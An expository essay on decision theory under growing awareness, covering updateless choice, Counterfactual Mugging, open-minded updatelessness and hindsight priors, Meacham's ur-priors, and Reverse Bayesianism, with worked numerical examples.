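# Constructing the prior an agent would have held had it been aware from the start

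## Unawareness, growing awareness and updateless choice

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. On the standard account, the agent starts with a set of probabilities, called its prior, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action that looks best given the revised probabilities. An updateless agent instead picks a complete plan using its prior and follows it even when later evidence makes a step look like a loss. Either kind of agent can choose badly if its prior leaves out something important. Under a proposal called open-minded updatelessness, an updateless agent that thinks of a possibility it had missed rebuilds its prior and re-evaluates its plan. How to rebuild the prior is an open problem, which draws on work by economists and philosophers about agents who become aware of new possibilities,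 and on work about updateless choice that began in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong.

### Credences and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, so a contradiction gets 0, a tautology gets 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B when they cannot both be true. The agent has credences only in the propositions it can consider and those it can build from them using "and", "or" and "not".

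Conditionalization is the standard rule for revising credences on evidence. When the agent learns that A is true, and learns nothing more, its new credence in any proposition B should equal its old credence in B given A:

P_new(B) = P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) > 0.

In *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes an agent who wonders about the politics of a friend, Jan, and considers three options: liberal, centrist and conservative. Suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that the agent's credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the agent then learns for certain that Jan is not conservative. Conditionalization removes the 0.2 and divides the other two credences by 0.8, which gives 0.625 for liberal and 0.375 for centrist. The ratio between them stays at 5 to 3. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*,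 split conditionalization into two conditions that together are equivalent to it: the agent becomes certain of what it has learned, and its credences conditional on what it has learned do not change.

Now suppose someone mentions anarchism, which the agent had never thought of as an option for Jan. The rule has no way of taking this in. Let X and Y be the only hypotheses the agent has considered, so that P(X or Y) = 1, and let Z be a new hypothesis that is incompatible with both. Strictly speaking P(Z) does not exist, because Z was not among the propositions the agent had credences in, and the formula has nothing to work on. One could try to patch this by adding Z to the list and leaving the old credences alone. But then

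P(X or Y or Z) = P(X or Y) + P(Z) = 1 + P(Z),

and since no probability exceeds 1, P(Z) has to be 0. Evidence cannot rescue Z afterwards. For any evidence E with positive probability, P(Z and E) is at most P(Z), so P(Z | E) is 0 as well, however many black flags hang in Jan's window. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, meant for evidence that makes a proposition likelier without making it certain, does no better: it takes a weighted average of the old conditional credences, and an average of zeros is zero.

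To give Z any weight at all, the agent must let its credence in "X or Y" drop below 1, and conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Steele and Stefánsson locate the trouble in the kind of change involved. Ordinary learning tells the agent which of its possibilities are still open, whereas here the list of possibilities itself has changed. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, states flatly that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer to a completely new possibility. (An agent that had set some probability aside for a catch-all, the proposition that none of its hypotheses is true, would have some room to maneuver.)

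### Why unawareness is not probability zero

The old credences leave only 0 for Z, and some economists model unawareness as probability zero. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, argues that the two are different, because an agent has to be aware of an event to give it any probability, including zero. They also differ formally, because an agent that is unaware of an event is unaware of its negation too. Someone who has never conceived of earthquakes, for example, has no opinion on "no earthquake" either. Treating unawareness as probability zero would therefore give both the event and its negation probability zero, but their probabilities must sum to 1.

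Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, turns this into a test that an outside observer could run. Someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit is offered three contracts. The buyer bears the cost of the suit under contract 1, and the seller bears it under contract 2. Contract 3 is the same as contract 2 except that the buyer pays the seller something extra if there is no suit.

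A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but dislikes contract 3, which looks like a sure extra payment. A buyer who gives "no lawsuit" probability zero is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but dislikes contract 1. A buyer who missed the relevant clauses and never thought of a lawsuit is indifferent among all three, which no assignment of probabilities can produce.

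It is less clear how often being unaware of a possibility leads to different behavior than ruling it out. In Li's example, an urn holds red, black and white balls, and Alex is unaware of the red ones. Alex cannot bet on "not red" but can bet on "black or white", which is equivalent in this urn. Alex would take that bet as readily as someone who had ruled red out. Asking Alex about red balls would not test for the difference, because the question would make Alex aware of them.

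Suppose Alex was indifferent about a bet that wins $10 on black and loses $10 on white, which suggests a credence of one half in each, and then finds out about red balls. If Alex is color-blind and had been mistaking red for black, the half assigned to black now covers black and red together. If Alex had been mistaking red for white, the credence in black stays at one half, and white and red split the other half. So Alex's new credence in black depends not only on the old one but also on which colors Alex had been confusing, which Alex could not have known at the time.

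Awareness can also fail in more ordinary ways. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that standard, absent-mindedness and gaps in the science of the day are both forms of unawareness. One of their examples is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some saw imported coal as a reasonable alternative. Coal's effect on the climate, now one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, played no part in the decision.

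### Expansion and refinement

Awareness can grow in two basic ways, and Steele and Stefánsson illustrate them with a trip to the cinema. A filmgoer knows that the local cinema shows one international film each evening but not which one. The filmgoer has thought of two languages and two genres, which makes four possibilities:

| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | French thriller | French comedy |
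| **German** | German thriller | German comedy |

Then it occurs to the filmgoer that the film could be a drama. This is expansion, in which the agent adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **French** | as before | as before | new: French drama |
| **German** | as before | as before | new: German drama |

Alternatively, the filmgoer might start from the first table and remember that their French and German are poor, and that the evening will also depend on how difficult the language is. This is refinement, because each old possibility splits in two and no new kind of film is added.

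| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **French, difficult** | difficult French thriller | difficult French comedy |
| **French, easy** | easy French thriller | easy French comedy |
| **German, difficult** | difficult German thriller | difficult German comedy |
| **German, easy** | easy German thriller | easy German comedy |

The formal version starts from basic propositions such as "French" and "Thriller". A possibility assigns true or false to each of them in a way the agent regards as consistent. Four basic propositions allow sixteen assignments, but the filmgoer assumes that a film has exactly one main language and exactly one genre, which leaves four. The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions that are true in it. "French thriller" and "French drama" both have length 2, so expansion takes the filmgoer from four possibilities to six without making any of them longer.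 "Easy French thriller" has length 3, and refinement takes the filmgoer from four possibilities to eight. A refinement can also be partial. If only the French films came in difficult and easy versions, there would be six possibilities, four of them longer than before. Expansion and refinement can also happen at once, when the filmgoer becomes aware of drama and difficulty together.

Conditionalization fails for a different reason in each case. After a refinement, the arithmetic allows all the old credences to stay the same. If "French thriller" had 0.25, its two versions can split that 0.25, but the old credences don't determine how. After an expansion, the old credences can't all stay the same unless drama gets zero. Otherwise, the credence in "thriller or comedy" must fall from 1, and the old credences don't determine how far, or whether thriller and comedy should lose credence in proportion.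 Under Reverse Bayesianism, the best-known rule in this area, they should.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

The standard illustration of updateless choice comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Omega then asks for the $100 and will never come back.

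A policy is a plan that says what to do in every situation the agent might meet, and here only two matter: pay when asked, or refuse. By the prior, which gives each side of the coin 0.5, their expected values are

pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

An agent that conditionalizes on tails does a different sum. Heads now has probability 0, and the $10,000 drops out:

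pay: 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100

refuse: $0.

So the same agent, with the same values, favors paying before the toss and refusing after it. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on updateless decision theory, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse when Omega asks, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. With advance notice, the agent could commit itself to paying. Nesov imagines it signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refuses. But the agent gets no notice, so it will pay only if its way of making decisions leads it to.

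An updateless agent pays. It ranks policies by the prior and then carries out whatever the best one prescribes for the situation it is in. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the quantity it maximizes as

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) × u(o),

where σ is a policy, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(σ → o) is the prior probability that the policy leads to that outcome, and u(o) is how much the agent values it.

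Despite its name, an updateless agent does respond to what it sees. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that first set out the idea, gives a simple example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one by one, and the agent earns points for accurate forecasts. The best policy is to forecast red with a probability equal to the share of red balls remaining, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Conditionalization would give the same forecasts. The two approaches differ only where an action in one branch affects what happens in another, as when Omega's payment on heads depends on the agent's answer on tails. In that case, the updateless agent still gives the heads branch its full prior weight, even though it knows that the coin landed tails.

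Many people find this hard to accept, because the agent gives up a real $100 for the sake of $10,000 that it will never receive. The objection is stronger when the request is repeated. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns every week with the same request about the same coin toss. An updateless agent with the usual prior pays every time, forever, for the sake of the world where the coin landed heads, even though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

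### When the prior lacks a hypothesis

Whether paying is right depends entirely on the prior. If the agent had started with a credence in tails above 100/101 (about 0.99), the first sum would have been negative and the updateless agent would have refused. As Demski notes, the story begins with the coin already showing tails, so whoever applies the theory has to construct a prior that still gives heads an even chance.

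An updateless agent's choice also depends on the rest of its prior, including hypotheses about beings that never turn up. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Omega's game. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it meets Omega, but an updateless agent still includes the branch in which No-mega came when it compares policies.

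A gap in the prior is worse for an updateless agent than for one that updates. As an agent updates, evidence gradually outweighs its starting credences, at least among the hypotheses it has thought of. An updateless agent instead bases every decision on its starting credences. If it has never conceived of No-mega, it pays Omega, and its calculations give it no reason to hesitate. If it should have given No-mega an even chance, paying was worth $2,475 and refusing was worth $5,000.

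Committing early makes gaps like this more likely. Macé and colleagues, who are concerned with AI systems that might commit to a strategy hastily, observe that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think of what matters. According to Li, an agent that expects its preferences to change usually has reason to restrict its future choices, but if it expects them to change because it will have become aware of more, it should prefer to have those later preferences now.

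Adding the new hypothesis is harder for an updateless agent than for one that updates. When an updating agent first thinks of No-mega, it needs only a current credence in it, which it can then update as usual. An updateless agent judges its policies by its original prior, so it needs the credence it should have had in No-mega before it had heard of it.

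## What the hindsight prior is and what it is used for

An agent that has committed to paying Omega and then hears of No-mega can keep acting as if it hadn't, or it can ask what it should have planned. Macé and colleagues call the first kind of agent "closed-minded" and the second "open-minded".

A closed-minded agent never departs from its plan, so if its prior left out something important, its plan never gets better. Occasionally the agent also has no plan it can follow. For example, a player might discover halfway through a board game that a rule forbids the move they had settled on. Macé and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem, since the player could make the closest move that the rules allow, or be open-minded only in such cases.

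According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent revises its prior whenever its awareness grows. It adopts the prior that, by its "current (post-awareness-growth) lights", it should have had at "time 0" over everything it is now aware of. They call this having open-minded priors; a more descriptive name for the resulting prior is the hindsight prior. Time 0 is the moment whose point of view the agent takes when it becomes updateless, and the agent may already have some experience by then. For someone playing a game, time 0 might be the start of the game, when the player already knows a good deal about people and games.

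The version of the theory that they favor has the cumbersome name "ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness", where "ex ante" means "from the standpoint of the outset". Each time its awareness grows, the agent forms its hindsight prior and switches to the policy that is best by that prior, out of those that fit what it has already done. In symbols, it maximizes

U_h(σ) = Σ p_h(σ → o) × u(o).

The only change from the ordinary updateless formula is the subscript h, which stands for the agent's history: what it has observed, what it has done, and what it has become aware of. The prior p_h changes when the agent thinks of something new and stays put when it merely observes something. (The name "open-minded updatelessness" has since come to cover other ways of letting an updateless agent's probabilities change without fully updating on evidence, including Demski's later work.)

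### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). In the version that Macé and colleagues use, one driver is a predictor who knows exactly how the other, Alice, will respond to either move. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Her policy therefore has to cover both the case where the predictor has swerved and the case where it has dared.

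Alice's best outcome is 0, which she gets if she dares and the predictor swerves. She gets −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, she gets less than 0.

A normal predictor chooses what is best for itself given Alice's policy. It swerves if she would dare even against a daring predictor, and it dares if she would back down. A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what. This type also includes predictors who dare by mistake or because they misjudged Alice. Macé and colleagues think the more plausible real cases are in bargaining, where the other side may have committed itself because of an idea of fairness the agent has never conceived of.

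Let p(C) be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Her four policies then compare as follows.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | it swerves: 0 | crash: −10 | −10p(C) |
| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares | it dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve if it swerves, dare if it dares | it swerves: less than 0 | crash: −10 | never better than −10p(C) |
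| Always swerve | it dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice only has to compare always daring, which is worth −10p(C), with swerving when the predictor dares, which is worth −1. Swerving is better when p(C) is above 1/10, the loss from backing down divided by the loss from a crash. If a crash were worth −100 instead of −10, she should swerve once p(C) passed 1/100.

An agent that waits for the predictor's move and then does what looks best always swerves when the predictor dares, since −1 is better than −10. A normal predictor predicts this and dares, so the agent gets −1 every time. An updateless Alice with a small p(C) does better on average, because normal predictors swerve.

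### When Alice has not thought of the crazy predictor

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of the crazy type. Her prior gives probability 1 to the predictor being normal, so always daring is worth 0 and she chooses that policy. Then the predictor dares, which is impossible in her model of the game given her policy. Macé and colleagues assume that she now thinks of the crazy predictor, though they note that she might instead have thought, for instance, that the predictor really swerved and she misperceived it.

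A closed-minded Alice ignores the new thought and dares. An open-minded Alice asks what p(C) should have been at the start of the game. She swerves if the answer is above 1/10, and otherwise she also dares.

Suppose the answer is 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so Alice dares. But a normal predictor would have foreseen that and swerved, so the predictor coming toward her must be crazy, and she is about to crash. If she conditionalized on what she has seen, given her own policy, her credence in the crazy type would go to 1 and she would swerve. She dares for the same reason she would pay Omega, which is that the policy does best on average under the prior.

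Suppose instead that Alice follows the principle of indifference, which divides credence equally among the hypotheses. Then p(C) is 1/2 and always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues give this as an unrealistic example. They suggest that, slightly more realistically, Alice might consider the evolutionary processes that could have shaped the predictor and how often they produce drivers who never back down.

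If the payoffs, evidence and decision rule are held fixed, raising p(C) from 0.09 to 0.11 makes Alice swerve instead of crash. A reader of the proposal suggested that it would have helped if she had initially reserved some probability for possibilities she hadn't thought of. The authors agreed that this might have made her more careful about committing, but she would still need to assign a probability to the crazy predictor once she had thought of it.

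A normal predictor who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of the crazy type can profit by daring, because daring makes her think of that type. Macé and colleagues accept this drawback on the grounds that swerving is still the best policy under the prior Alice now thinks she should have had.

### Three readings of the missing prior

Three questions about Alice's missing number are easy to confuse. If she had thought of the crazy predictor at the outset, what would she in fact have believed? What should she have believed by the standards she had then? What should she have believed by the standards she has now?

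These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Alice had just witnessed a crash when the game began, and that if she had thought of a crazy driver then, fear would have led her to a credence of 0.3. Her rule for setting priors at the time was the principle of indifference, which gives 0.5. She now thinks this rule is poor and that she should have asked how long drivers who always dare tend to survive. When she applies that reasoning to what she knew at the start of the game, she gets 0.04.

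| Question | p(C) | Value of always daring | What Alice does when dared |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would she have believed? | 0.3 | −3 | swerves |
| What should she have believed, by her standards then? | 0.5 | −5 | swerves |
| What should she have believed, by her standards now? | 0.04 | −0.4 | dares |

Macé and colleagues define hindsight priors as those the agent *should* have assigned, judged by its *current* standards. "Should" excludes the 0.3 assigned out of fear, and "current" excludes the 0.5. Macé and colleagues leave some room in how to understand "should have assigned", but they find it attractive for the agent to have principles that yield a prior for any awareness state and to reapply them each time its awareness grows. These principles may change as the agent reflects.

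There are good reasons not to ask what Alice would in fact have believed. Her fright has nothing to do with how common crazy drivers are. The question may not even have a definite answer, since her reaction would have depended on who raised the possibility and how. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes similar trouble with measuring how far evidence supports a theory by asking what someone would have believed without that evidence. In an example he takes from Patrick Maher, an author knows her work is popular and regards this as evidence that it is important. If she hadn't known it was popular, she would not have thought popularity was evidence of importance. Her counterfactual beliefs are therefore a bad guide to what she now takes the evidence to support.

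Using Alice's old standards avoids this, but it means filling the gap in her prior with a method she has given up. She might have rejected the principle of indifference, for example, because it gives a different answer if she lists crazy drivers in red cars and crazy drivers in blue cars as separate hypotheses. The probability of a crazy driver then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though nothing about the road has changed. It would be odd for her to rebuild her prior because it lacked a hypothesis and then set that hypothesis's probability by a rule she thinks arbitrary. Macé and colleagues have a similar worry about early AI systems, whose priors might not rest on any reasonable principle.

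Current standards have a drawback too, because the agent at the outset has to trust whatever it later becomes. Reflection might improve its principles or corrupt them. One reason Macé and colleagues give for an open-minded agent to make itself closed-minded is that it may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.

### Principles as an input

Macé and colleagues don't explain how Alice should arrive at her number. They treat a theory of how to set priors as an input to their model. In an appendix they mention the principle of indifference and the idea of giving more weight to simple or natural hypotheses, but they add that applying such principles to every awareness state will often take too much computation. They also mention reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses fixed. This doesn't help Alice, because she had only one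 hypothesis about the predictor and the rule doesn't directly constrain the probability of a new one.

Open-minded updatelessness determines a policy only once p(C) has a value, so two agents who both follow it faithfully can do opposite things if one starts from 0.05 and the other from 0.5. One reader of the proposal thought that the principles for setting priors should come first, because too much depends on them, and doubted that any of the candidate principles was even a useful starting point. The proposal doesn't express confidence in them either. It offers the hope that an agent could revise its priors as it discovers better principles, but concedes that such principles may not exist.

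### Meacham's plans and ur-priors

Another reader pointed out that philosophers already had a roughly similar theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) discusses agents who would do better if they could irrevocably commit themselves to a course of action. One of its cases is Satan's Apple, which comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, getting through all of them in two minutes. Each piece she accepts gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is thrown out of Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

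Taking any given piece leaves Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because a single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop somewhere, she would, and she would have most of the apple and Eden as well.

Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" tells Eve to do what she would have bound herself to do, even though she can't bind herself. It ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could face, by

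CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

Here CS is the proposition that the agent follows a given strategy, the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows the strategy, and iu(w) is how much it initially values w. Apart from the notation, this is very close to the updateless formula. A natural objection is that people should act on their current beliefs, not their initial ones. Meacham replies that the theory does take current beliefs into account, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. Only the ranking of strategies depends on the initial credences.

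The theory also needs to specify which credences count as initial. Meacham considers using the agent's actual first credences but finds this arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to privilege the first over, say, the last. A more attractive option is to use ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. A third option, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

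Alice's actual first credences are no use to her because they contain no entry for the crazy predictor. Ur-priors might contain one. One of the open-minded proposal's authors, replying to the reader who brought up Meacham's theory, suggested treating the ur-prior as the prior the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware. The ur-prior would then change as awareness grows, and so would the ranking of plans.

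Can an ur-prior change, though? In the later paper on ur-priors, Meacham uses them to form beliefs instead of ranking plans. An agent's credences at any time should equal its ur-prior conditional on the evidence it has at that time:

cr(B) = up(B | E).

Whether this rule can handle a new theory depends on what an ur-prior is. If the ur-prior is the agent's actual initial credence function, which gave the new theory no weight, later evidence generally can't give the theory any weight. Alternatively, an ur-prior could be any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when conditionalized on the evidence at that time. But no function can do this if the agent's credence in a theory rises from zero while the evidence stays the same.

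On the account that works, ur-priors are the agent's evidential standards, which are features of its present state of mind. Roughly, they encode what the agent finds plausible before looking at any evidence. Since states of mind change, the agent can add a theory to its standards when it first thinks of that theory. Meacham considers several things the standards might consist of, including the agent's dispositions to form beliefs and its opinions about what it should believe given each possible body of evidence.

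If standards are opinions about what one should believe, they fit the hindsight prior well. If E₀ is the evidence Alice had at the start of the game, her hindsight prior is up(B | E₀), where up represents her current standards. An agent that updates can use the same standards, but it conditions on everything it has learned so far. If time 0 comes before any evidence, the hindsight prior and the ur-prior are the same.

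Meacham also suggests that an agent who isn't sure what its credence should be can average the candidates, weighting each by how likely it thinks that candidate is to be correct. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that p(C) should have been 0.04 or 0.2. The average is 0.12, which makes always daring worth −1.2, so she swerves. She would have dared if she had been sure of 0.04.

None of this determines how Alice's standards should change when she thinks of something new. Meacham acknowledges the gap and suggests that there may be no rules for such changes beyond the requirement that one's standards be reasonable at each moment. If the evidence only ever permits one rational state of belief, Alice's standards have no room for rational change. Her old ones were either right all along or a mistake, and her present ones are her latest attempt to get them right, though she still has to work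 out what the right ones are.

### Whether an agent can take its evidence back out

Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier post on commitment races, in which each side hurries to commit before the other does, helped motivate the proposal, but he was suspicious of the whole idea of reconstructing a prior. To reconstruct one, an agent has to separate the empirical evidence it has learned, which it removes, from its logical or a priori insights, which it keeps. Kokotajlo doubted that the two are so distinct. Even if they are, he thought, the problem that updatelessness was meant to solve for empirical evidence would recur for logical insights.

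Alice has this difficulty with her 0.04. She argues that drivers who always dare tend not to survive for long. If she is only thinking through what she already knew when the game began, the hindsight prior should reflect that argument. If her confidence in it comes partly from what she has seen since, the prior should exclude that part. People are not very good at telling these apart, and an error could put her on the wrong side of 1/10.

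Clifton replied with a variant of Counterfactual Mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical proposition. Suppose the agent becomes aware of the proposition and learns a proof of it at the same moment. An open-minded agent should set the proof aside and ask what credence it would have given the proposition if it had been aware of it from the start. But nobody knows how to assign such credences. Clifton agreed that this is a problem, but said it is a problem for any decision theory that relies on priors over logical propositions, not specifically for open-minded updatelessness.

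That seems right about mathematics, but it doesn't address the doubt about sorting one's evidence, which is a greater threat to an open-minded agent than to an ordinary updateless one. An ordinary updateless agent whose prior covers everything relevant assigned its probabilities before seeing the evidence, but an open-minded agent has to assign a prior probability when it already knows what happened. The choice of time 0 helps somewhat, since Alice can keep everything she knew before the game and needs to discount only what she learned later. But she later saw the predictor dare, which is how she came to think of a crazy predictor. If she gives that hypothesis a high prior because it explains the daring so well, she is using the evidence she was trying to leave out.

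## Keeping the old probability ratios

Unlike Alice, an agent that already had several hypotheses at least knows how likely it thought each was compared with the others. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that these comparisons should survive when awareness grows. Steele and Stefánsson state the rule as follows. For any two incompatible old hypotheses A and B that both had positive credence,

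P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B),

where P gives the agent's credences before its awareness grew and P+ gives them afterwards. For an open-minded updateless agent, P is the original prior and P+ is the hindsight prior.

Suppose the filmgoer from earlier gives thriller 0.6 and comedy 0.4, then thinks of drama and gives it 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the old genres. To keep the ratio between them at 3 to 2, the filmgoer multiplies each old credence by 0.75:

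thriller: 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

comedy: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

drama: 0.25.

If the filmgoer later learns that the film is not a drama, conditionalization removes that possibility and divides the two remaining credences by 0.75, which scales them back up to 0.6 and 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from reversing this ordinary Bayesian update, adding possibilities and scaling down the existing credences.

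Now suppose that instead of drama the filmgoer thinks of language difficulty, which is a refinement. Thriller and comedy are still the only genres, so their credences must still sum to 1. Because they must also keep the ratio 3 to 2, the coarse credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The rule allows the 0.6 to split into 0.2 for a difficult thriller and 0.4 for an easy one, or into 0.59 and 0.01.

Steele and Stefánsson apply the rule only to basic propositions, such as "thriller", and not to negations, such as "not a thriller". Before the filmgoer thought of drama, "not a thriller" covered only comedy and had credence 0.4. Now it covers comedy and drama and has credence 0.55. If the filmgoer also had to keep the ratio between "thriller" and "not a thriller", thriller would stay at 0.6, comedy would stay at 0.4, and drama would get 0.

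### Karni and Vierø's derivation

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Like many economists, they assume an observer can infer an agent's credences from the bets it prefers. Their agent has a set of possible acts and a set of possible consequences, and each state specifies the consequence of every act.

In the follow-up paper *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) give the example of an injured athlete who can take a painkiller or abstain. With either choice, the athlete expects to be ready to compete either next month or next year, so there are four states.

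| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the drug** | next month | next month | next year | next year |
| **Abstain** | next month | next year | next month | next year |

The athlete is sure that competing next month without the drug is impossible, so states 1 and 3 have probability zero. States 2 and 4 get 0.5 each.

If the athlete thinks of a new consequence, such as never competing again, the change is an expansion. Each of the two acts now has three possible consequences, so there are nine states, five of them new. If the athlete instead thinks of a new act, such as having surgery, the change is a refinement. Each of the four old states splits in two according to what surgery would lead to, which gives eight states.

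Karni and Vierø also cover discoveries that an act can have a consequence the agent had thought of but ruled out. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They didn't know that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. On this model, such a discovery raises a state's probability from zero, which conditionalization can't do. It also lowers the probabilities of the other states by the same proportion.

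At each level of awareness, the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Two further axioms connect its preferences before and after an expansion:

- *Invariant risk preferences.* The agent ranks lotteries with known odds over the old consequences as it did before.
- *Awareness consistency.* Take two bets on the old states and extend them so that they pay the same as each other in every new state. The agent ranks the extended bets as it ranked the originals.

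For refinements, a parallel axiom replaces each old state with the group of finer states it has split into.

Awareness consistency is what fixes the ratios. Suppose one bet gives the filmgoer 2 units of utility if the film is a thriller, and another gives 3 units if it is a comedy. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, both are worth 1.2, so the filmgoer is indifferent. When drama comes up, let both bets also pay 1 unit if the film is a drama. The axiom requires the filmgoer to remain indifferent, so

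2 × P+(thriller) + 1 × P+(drama) = 3 × P+(comedy) + 1 × P+(drama).

The drama terms cancel, and thriller must still be to comedy as 3 is to 2, whatever credence drama gets.

Karni and Vierø's theorem does this for all bets at once. Given the standard axioms, an agent satisfies the two connecting axioms if and only if its utilities for the old consequences carry over (up to a change of scale) and the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay the same. The theorem therefore makes the rule only as plausible as awareness consistency.

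Karni and Vierø liken this axiom to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two bets should not depend on the cases where they pay the same. But the sure-thing principle concerns bets that an agent compares using a single set of credences. Awareness consistency also requires that thinking of a new state not change the agent's view of the old ones. Someone who treats the new possibility as evidence about the old ones, as in Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, will reject both the axiom and the rule.

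### Weaker assumptions

Experiments have found many systematic departures from expected utility theory, so it matters whether the rule depends on that theory. Karni and Vierø show that it doesn't in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013, revised 2015). They assume only that the agent has definite probabilities, uses them to turn each act into a lottery over consequences, and prefers lotteries that make better consequences more likely. They also replace awareness consistency with a weaker axiom about bets on a single old state. If the agent would rather bet on state 2 than take a lottery with a 40% chance of the same prize, it should still prefer that bet after an expansion, provided both options have a 40% chance of paying off in the new states.

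The weaker axioms allow for an agent that hates disappointment. Suppose it prefers a middling outcome for certain to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. It then discovers a further state in which both options lead to the worst outcome. Under the original axioms, this discovery can't change its preference, because both options do equally badly in the new state. But if the agent preferred the safe option because it could never disappoint, that reason no longer holds, and it might now prefer the gamble. The weaker axioms allow it to switch while keeping the old probability ratios.

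The original theory also assumed that every state the agent had thought possible remains possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø drop this assumption. In their example, the athlete discovers that the painkiller is highly addictive, so anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation and may never compete again. This discovery adds a state in which taking the drug ends the athlete's career and abstaining means competing next year. It also rules out state 2, in which taking the drug means competing next month. In the generalized theory, the agent keeps the probability ratios only between old states that remain possible. Here only state 4 remains possible, so there is no ratio to keep and the rule doesn't constrain the athlete.

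The athlete could also proceed in two steps, first adding the new state while keeping the old probability ratios, then conditionalizing on the falsity of state 2. The final credences can be the same either way, but an athlete who has to make a decision after the first step and before the second might still take the drug, since competing next month still seems possible. Separating the steps matters more for a hindsight prior. If the athlete learned only after time 0 that the drug is addictive, the new state belongs in the prior but the evidence against state 2 does not, and the one-step version combines the two.

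### The argument from rigidity

Philosophers have reached the same rule without starting from preferences. Conditionalization requires an agent's credences conditional on what it has learned to stay the same, a property known as rigidity. The philosopher Richard Bradley, in a 2017 passage that Steele and Stefánsson quote, carries this over to growing awareness. If D is the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true, the new credences conditional on D should equal the old unconditional ones:

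P+(A | D) = P(A).

In the filmgoer's case, D is "thriller or comedy", which now has credence 0.75, and 0.45 / 0.75 is 0.6, as required. In general, if A can be true only when D is, then P+(A) = P(A) × P+(D). Every such hypothesis shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between them can't change. (Wenmackers and Romeijn argue similarly for competing scientific theories.)

Rigidity is appealing because it is conservative. The agent changes only what the discovery forces it to change. The filmgoer has to take credence from other genres to give some to drama, but merely thinking of drama seems to provide no reason to favor thrillers over comedies.

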